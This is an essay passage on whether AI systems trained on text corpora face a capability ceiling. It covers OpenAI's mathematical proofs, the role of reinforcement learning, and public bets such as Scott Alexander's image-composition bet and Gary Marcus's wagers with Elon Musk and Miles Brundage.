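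OpenAI denies having seen the pair's work before they released it. It acknowledges their priority on the problem they solved and says that its own proofs differ significantly from theirs, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. It also admits that it began its effort after hearing a rumour which it later traced to the pair. A rumour contains no proof, but learning that a problem may be within reach and worth the expense is valuable help. A literature search would not reveal whether unpublished ideas had also entered the training data. Epoch's tests avoid the risk of a well-timed rumour, since Bloom fixed the list beforehand, but they can't rule out private notes in a company's training data.

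### Did learning from a corpus do it?

Critics can accept every proof and still deny that learning from a corpus produced them. Developers trained these models by reinforcement learning on tasks with a clear pass or fail, ran thousands of agents at once and used software to reject bad proofs. Sophia Chen of *Wired*, quoted in The Week, wrote that OpenAI "approached the proof with brute force". The Yang-Mills result similarly seems to suggest that the AI supplied labour to carry out ideas people already had. It builds on a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s, and the physicist Edward Witten believes that ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s.

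But search alone can't explain the results. Even a 1,000-token proof is one of 10^5,000 possible sequences from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, and the agents working on Navier-Stokes produced only about 10^11 tokens. The network must have narrowed the choice enormously before any search could succeed. OpenAI says the agents found their proof before it was checked in Lean, so the check can't have guided them. The Indian Express article *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a report that nearly all of the October results came from one agent answering one prompt.

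Reinforcement learning is harder for defenders to dismiss. Its rewards come from checking answers, so the finished model has learned from more than its corpus. Defenders can reply that a reward has no effect until the model earns one. A program that plays chess at random will sometimes win and can learn from its wins, but a network that had never read any mathematics would almost never produce a valid proof by chance. Pre-training therefore made the later learning possible, even if it was not sufficient.

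Both sides are partly right. The results refute the claim that systems first trained on a corpus can only rearrange its contents, but they don't show how far pre-training alone would go. As with the ARC games, finding that out would require testing Astra's base model under the same conditions, although nobody has trained base models to work on a problem for hours.

### Fields without a proof checker

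TechSpot notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply in areas such as creative work or ethics, where correctness is less clear-cut than in mathematics. The 722 manuscripts show that errors can get through even in mathematics when there is no checker. The same model that produced hundreds of valid Lean proofs also produced a paper with a sign error that invalidated its argument.

Models can sometimes write proofs that satisfy human judges without a machine check. In the second round of the First Proof project, which Adamczewski and Bloom describe, mathematicians set ten problems that they had solved but not published. Thirty referees read the answers of four AI systems, written in ordinary mathematical prose, and answers to seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. Mathematicians usually agree on whether a proof is valid once they have read it carefully, but experts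 in history or politics can study the same argument for years and still disagree, and in medicine the decisive check may be a long trial.

The evidence from other fields is less encouraging. CogGym found that agreement with human judgments improved much more slowly than scores in mathematics and coding, and METR's staff did not find the evaluations that models designed for them useful. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence about what models can learn where answers are easy to check, but weak evidence about other intellectual work. Much of that work is deciding which questions to ask, which Epoch's benchmark doesn't test because Bloom chose the problems. Some of the questions in OpenAI's October release were so specialised that mathematicians suspect the model posed them itself. Infobae reports that Scientific American asked OpenAI about this but the company did not answer.

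## Criteria fixed in advance: public bets on what AI will be able to do

Most of the disputes over OpenAI's proofs began after the company announced them, when everyone knew which standard would favour their side. Some critics and defenders have tried to avoid this by betting. They agree on what a system has to do, and by when, before they know the outcome.

A criterion fixed in advance gives stronger evidence because it stops people from searching for the result they want. Suppose there is no ceiling and a model can do 90% of the tasks of some kind. A critic who names one task beforehand has a 10% chance of seeing the model fail. A critic who tries 20 tasks and reports only the failures will find at least one with probability 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If such tasks lay beyond a ceiling, both critics would see the model fail. Failure on the named task is therefore ten times as likely with a ceiling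 as without one, while a failure found by searching is only slightly more likely with a ceiling. A defender who tries 20 hard tasks and publishes the one success has the same unfair advantage.

### What a usable criterion needs

The two sides of a bet have to agree on a task, a threshold for success, a date and a judge. *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* specifies, for example, that a machine must unload an ordinary dishwasher into a cabinet without breaking anything, in less than 120% of the average time people take.

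Who judges a criterion matters most when its threshold depends on taste. *Hurtling through 2026* scores its author's earlier criteria as of August 2026. One was that AI would solve the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad. Several systems got perfect scores, so nobody needed to debate it. Another was that AI would make an original visual novel that the author found decidedly better than an existing one, which only the author can judge.

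For a bet to bear on the ceiling dispute, the two sides also have to say what its result would show about learning from huge training corpora. Most bets leave this out. In *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects Over the Next Three Years* (2026), for example, deBoer proposed a bet on how AI will affect the world. If the effects turned out small, the reason could be a limit in the models or slow adoption by companies.

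### Alexander's image bet

At its release in 2022, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 often drew the right things in the wrong arrangement. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. As with the SCAN commands, the model could produce the parts but could not combine them as instructed. The blogger Scott Alexander expected the problem to go away within months. A commenter called Vitor replied that such models lacked an internal model of the world, and that truly solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building human-level intelligence.

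They bet $100. As Alexander (2025), in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, sets out the terms, the best image model available on 1 June 2025 would receive five prompts:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory who is looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding through a desert on a llama that has a bell on its tail, as digital art
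- a 3D render of the astronaut and the fox with lipstick
- a farmer holding a red basketball in a cathedral, as pixel art

The model would draw each scene ten times. Alexander would win if, for three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement. This threshold is easier to meet than it seems. A model with a 10% chance of getting any one picture right would have a 65% chance of producing at least one correct picture per prompt, which would give Alexander a 77% chance of winning.

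Three months later, *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months* (2022) announced that Google's Imagen had met the criteria for the cat, llama and basketball pictures. Imagen refused to draw people, so Alexander had asked for robots instead. Readers objected, and Surge AI, which labels data for AI developers, had ten of its labelers check the pictures. They accepted the cat but split five to five on the llama, because the bell looked like a globe and might not have been attached. None of them thought the robot with the basketball was a farmer. Alexander had known the prompts when he judged the pictures, so Surge AI also showed the pictures to people without the prompts and asked them to guess what the prompts were. Nobody mentioned a farmer or a cathedral. Alexander withdrew his claim and agreed to wait the full three years.

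| Date | Model | Scored by | Prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | a LessWrong user | 4 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 |

The LessWrong score comes from *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, and Alexander was apparently looking at the same pictures. The final result also took some judgment. Gwern accepted the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint, but GPT-4o had passed all five prompts on the first try, so Alexander's victory did not depend on that call.

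### What the critics conceded

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but denied that this showed, as Alexander claimed, that AI had mastered composition in images. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on similar pictures. Marcus then tried a new prompt, for a row of five characters that included a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels. GPT-4o got it wrong four times in a row. Alexander had also found a failure when he asked for a fox with lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven together. He compared this to a person trying to remember a long request after hearing it once, but admitted that he couldn't prove it.

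Memorized prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Marcus also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. A better bet would have kept the prompts secret or had someone write new ones of the same kind on the last day. In *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, Chen had asked how well the bet's five prompts measured image understanding, even though he expected Alexander to win.

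The terms also didn't restrict how the model worked. In 2022, Alexander took Imagen's results as some evidence that "simple scaling and normal progress" were enough. A reader of Marcus's newsletter pointed out that Imagen, unlike DALL-E 2, used a large language model trained on ordinary text. The improvement from DALL-E 2 to Imagen therefore couldn't show what scale alone would do. The outcome of the bet refuted Vitor's expectation about the date and counts against the view that drawing such scenes would take human-level intelligence, but it hardly tests whether a larger DALL-E 2 would have been able to draw them.

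Marcus ended by predicting that failures like these would still be easy to find in late 2027 because, he argued, language models have built-in limits. Unlike Alexander's bet, this prediction is explicitly linked to the method, but it sets no threshold for "easy". Marcus had found half a dozen failures in less than an hour. If a future model drew 95% of such scenes correctly, finding six failures would take about 120 attempts, and the two sides could still disagree about whether that was easy.

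### Marcus's tasks for Musk and Brundage

In 2022, Elon Musk said he expected artificial general intelligence by 2029. Marcus, in *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, offered to bet $100,000 against it and listed five things AI would not be able to do in 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and convert mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI did three of them. Others added to the stake, and Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) repeated the offer in *Fortune*, in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000*. Musk never accepted. Two years later, Marcus added that a single system must do all three. The word "general" implies this, but three separate systems would have met the original wording.

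Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had just left OpenAI, did take a bet with Marcus. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they kept four of the five 2022 tasks, dropped the cooking and added six more. If AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those odds, Brundage needed to be about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worth taking. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put his chance at 17%. Forecasters on the same site gave a 96% chance that AI would do more than two of the 2022 tasks before 2030.

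A panel that both men accept will decide the bet. The judges may consult anyone and take months. They will judge whether a task is feasible at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, so a task can count even if no company has tried it. Developers may adapt a system somewhat to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count.

There is no verdict yet. In September 2026, Marcus wrote in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". The table compares his count with other evidence.

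| Task | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, including its jokes and plot twists | Unmet by Marcus's count |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Disputed |
| Write obituaries of *New York Times* quality without invented facts | Unmet by Marcus's count |
| Learn almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it | Disputed |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Unmet by Marcus's count |
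| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Unmet by Marcus's count |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Unmet |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Unmet |
| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries | Disputed |
| Convert published proofs into checkable form | Disputed |

In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor judged that AI could "perhaps" pass the task involving a novel by the end of 2025. Taylor also confirmed Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by then.

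Marcus wrote just before the release of GPT-6 Astra, which strengthened AI's case on video games. With the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly all levels of ARC-AGI-3. But those levels are small grid puzzles, and the bet requires success at almost any game. According to NYU Tandon's *Humans Can Still Beat AI at Video Games*, Julian Togelius found that people learn unfamiliar games far faster than any AI model. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July, before Astra, that AI had struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game.

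The criterion for converting proofs has the clearest threshold. A system has to convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics that rely only on theorems found in existing Lean libraries or reachable with a little extra reading. A system that succeeds with 95% of papers would pass only 36% of the time. Astra's translation of the Navier-Stokes proof was far larger than such a test would require, but the Lean version departs from the written argument. The judges would have to decide whether proving the same theorem with a different valid argument counts as a conversion.

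The strongest candidate for the discovery task may be a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Inc. Russia reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published a proof on 20 November that he produced with Claude and that runs to more than 17 million lines of Lean. Andrew Sutherland's technical checks had succeeded by 27 November, but the Clay Institute has not recognised the proof. Even if it is correct, Marcus could point out that the task requires "little or no human involvement", and could argue that proving what most mathematicians already believed is not "paradigm-shifting".

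The judges' view of this task could decide the bet. Three of the ten tasks require work of Pulitzer, Oscar or Nobel calibre, and Brundage can't win with the other seven alone. If the judges reject every discovery, he will need a prize-worthy book or screenplay.

### What winning or losing would show

Marcus could lose the bet and still argue that the field depends too heavily on deep learning. In 2022 he told Musk that rare situations were not literally unsolvable, but that the field would have to move past that dependence to solve them. His terms with Brundage do not rule out a system that passes with the help of a proof checker, a code interpreter and reinforcement learning. Such a system might be what Marcus had in mind, depending on whether those tools count as part of what was learned.

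If an AI system completed eight of the tasks in his bet with Brundage, Marcus would have more trouble denying that it was general, because the two agreed in 2024 that this would be strong evidence of general intelligence. In 2026, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argued in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that general intelligence had never meant success on a fixed set of tasks. The two positions are compatible, because success on the tasks can be evidence of general intelligence without defining it, but Marcus could not use the later argument to dismiss a defeat under terms he had accepted.

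A win for Marcus would be weak evidence of a ceiling, because AI could fall short of eight tasks by failing to write a great novel, which very few people can do. Failing the film or legal brief task would be stronger evidence, since ordinary adults can do the first and ordinary lawyers can do the second.

Defenders can lose a bet because progress came later than they predicted, even if the trend continues. Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) showed a forecast of about 90% that an image model would pass to Chen's satisfaction in 2023. None did, but GPT-4o passed all five prompts about a year and a half later. A modest error about the pace of progress is enough to cause such a miss. If an ability needs three more doublings, it will arrive in 12 months if each doubling takes four months, but in 21 months if each takes seven.

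This excuse must have a limit. In April 2024 Musk expected AI to surpass any single human around the end of 2025, and in August 2026 he expected superhuman performance at everything digital by the end of 2027. A defender who wants the date to matter should say in advance how long a delay would count against the trend.

### The argument from the critics' record

Alexander sees his bet as one case in a long series. He argues that every time people have claimed AI could never do something without real understanding, AI has gone on to do it with better pattern-matching. He recalls that in 2020 Marcus cited GPT-2's failure to add 2 and 1 as a reason to invest in other approaches. But in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, Marcus says that nearly all the predictions he has made since 2001 about the limits of neural networks have held true.

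Alexander and Marcus can both say this because Alexander counts the examples, most of which later models handled, while Marcus counts general claims, such as that the systems would remain unreliable. Neither drew up a complete list beforehand. In Taylor's list, which is also a convenience sample, most of the graded predictions about 2025 overestimated progress, which suggests that optimists have a poor record too. One exception was Taylor's own forecast, which underestimated reasoning models. Taylor notes that people who expect a lot from AI are more likely to make such short-term predictions.

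Even if AI had passed every predicted limit so far, that would not show that it will pass the next one. Laplace's rule of succession gives a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) after n successes in n trials, or 92% after ten. But the rule treats the next limit as a random draw from the same collection as the earlier ones, and developers tend to get past the easier limits first, so those that remain are probably harder. In a talk quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI. A prominent cognitive scientist says we're nowhere close*, Marcus also argues that past success does not guarantee more, comparing scaling laws to Moore's Law, the trend in computer chips.

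Many past critics inferred a permanent limit from a striking failure, and that kind of argument has a poor record. A critic who proposes a new limit should therefore explain how it differs from the supposed limits that models later passed. For example, there may be no program that can check the answers, or hardly any text on the subject.

Defenders also can't use every limit that AI has passed to support a forecast about scaling, only those it passed through scaling alone. Competition mathematics, for example, doesn't qualify, because models overcame their weakness in it mainly through reinforcement learning.
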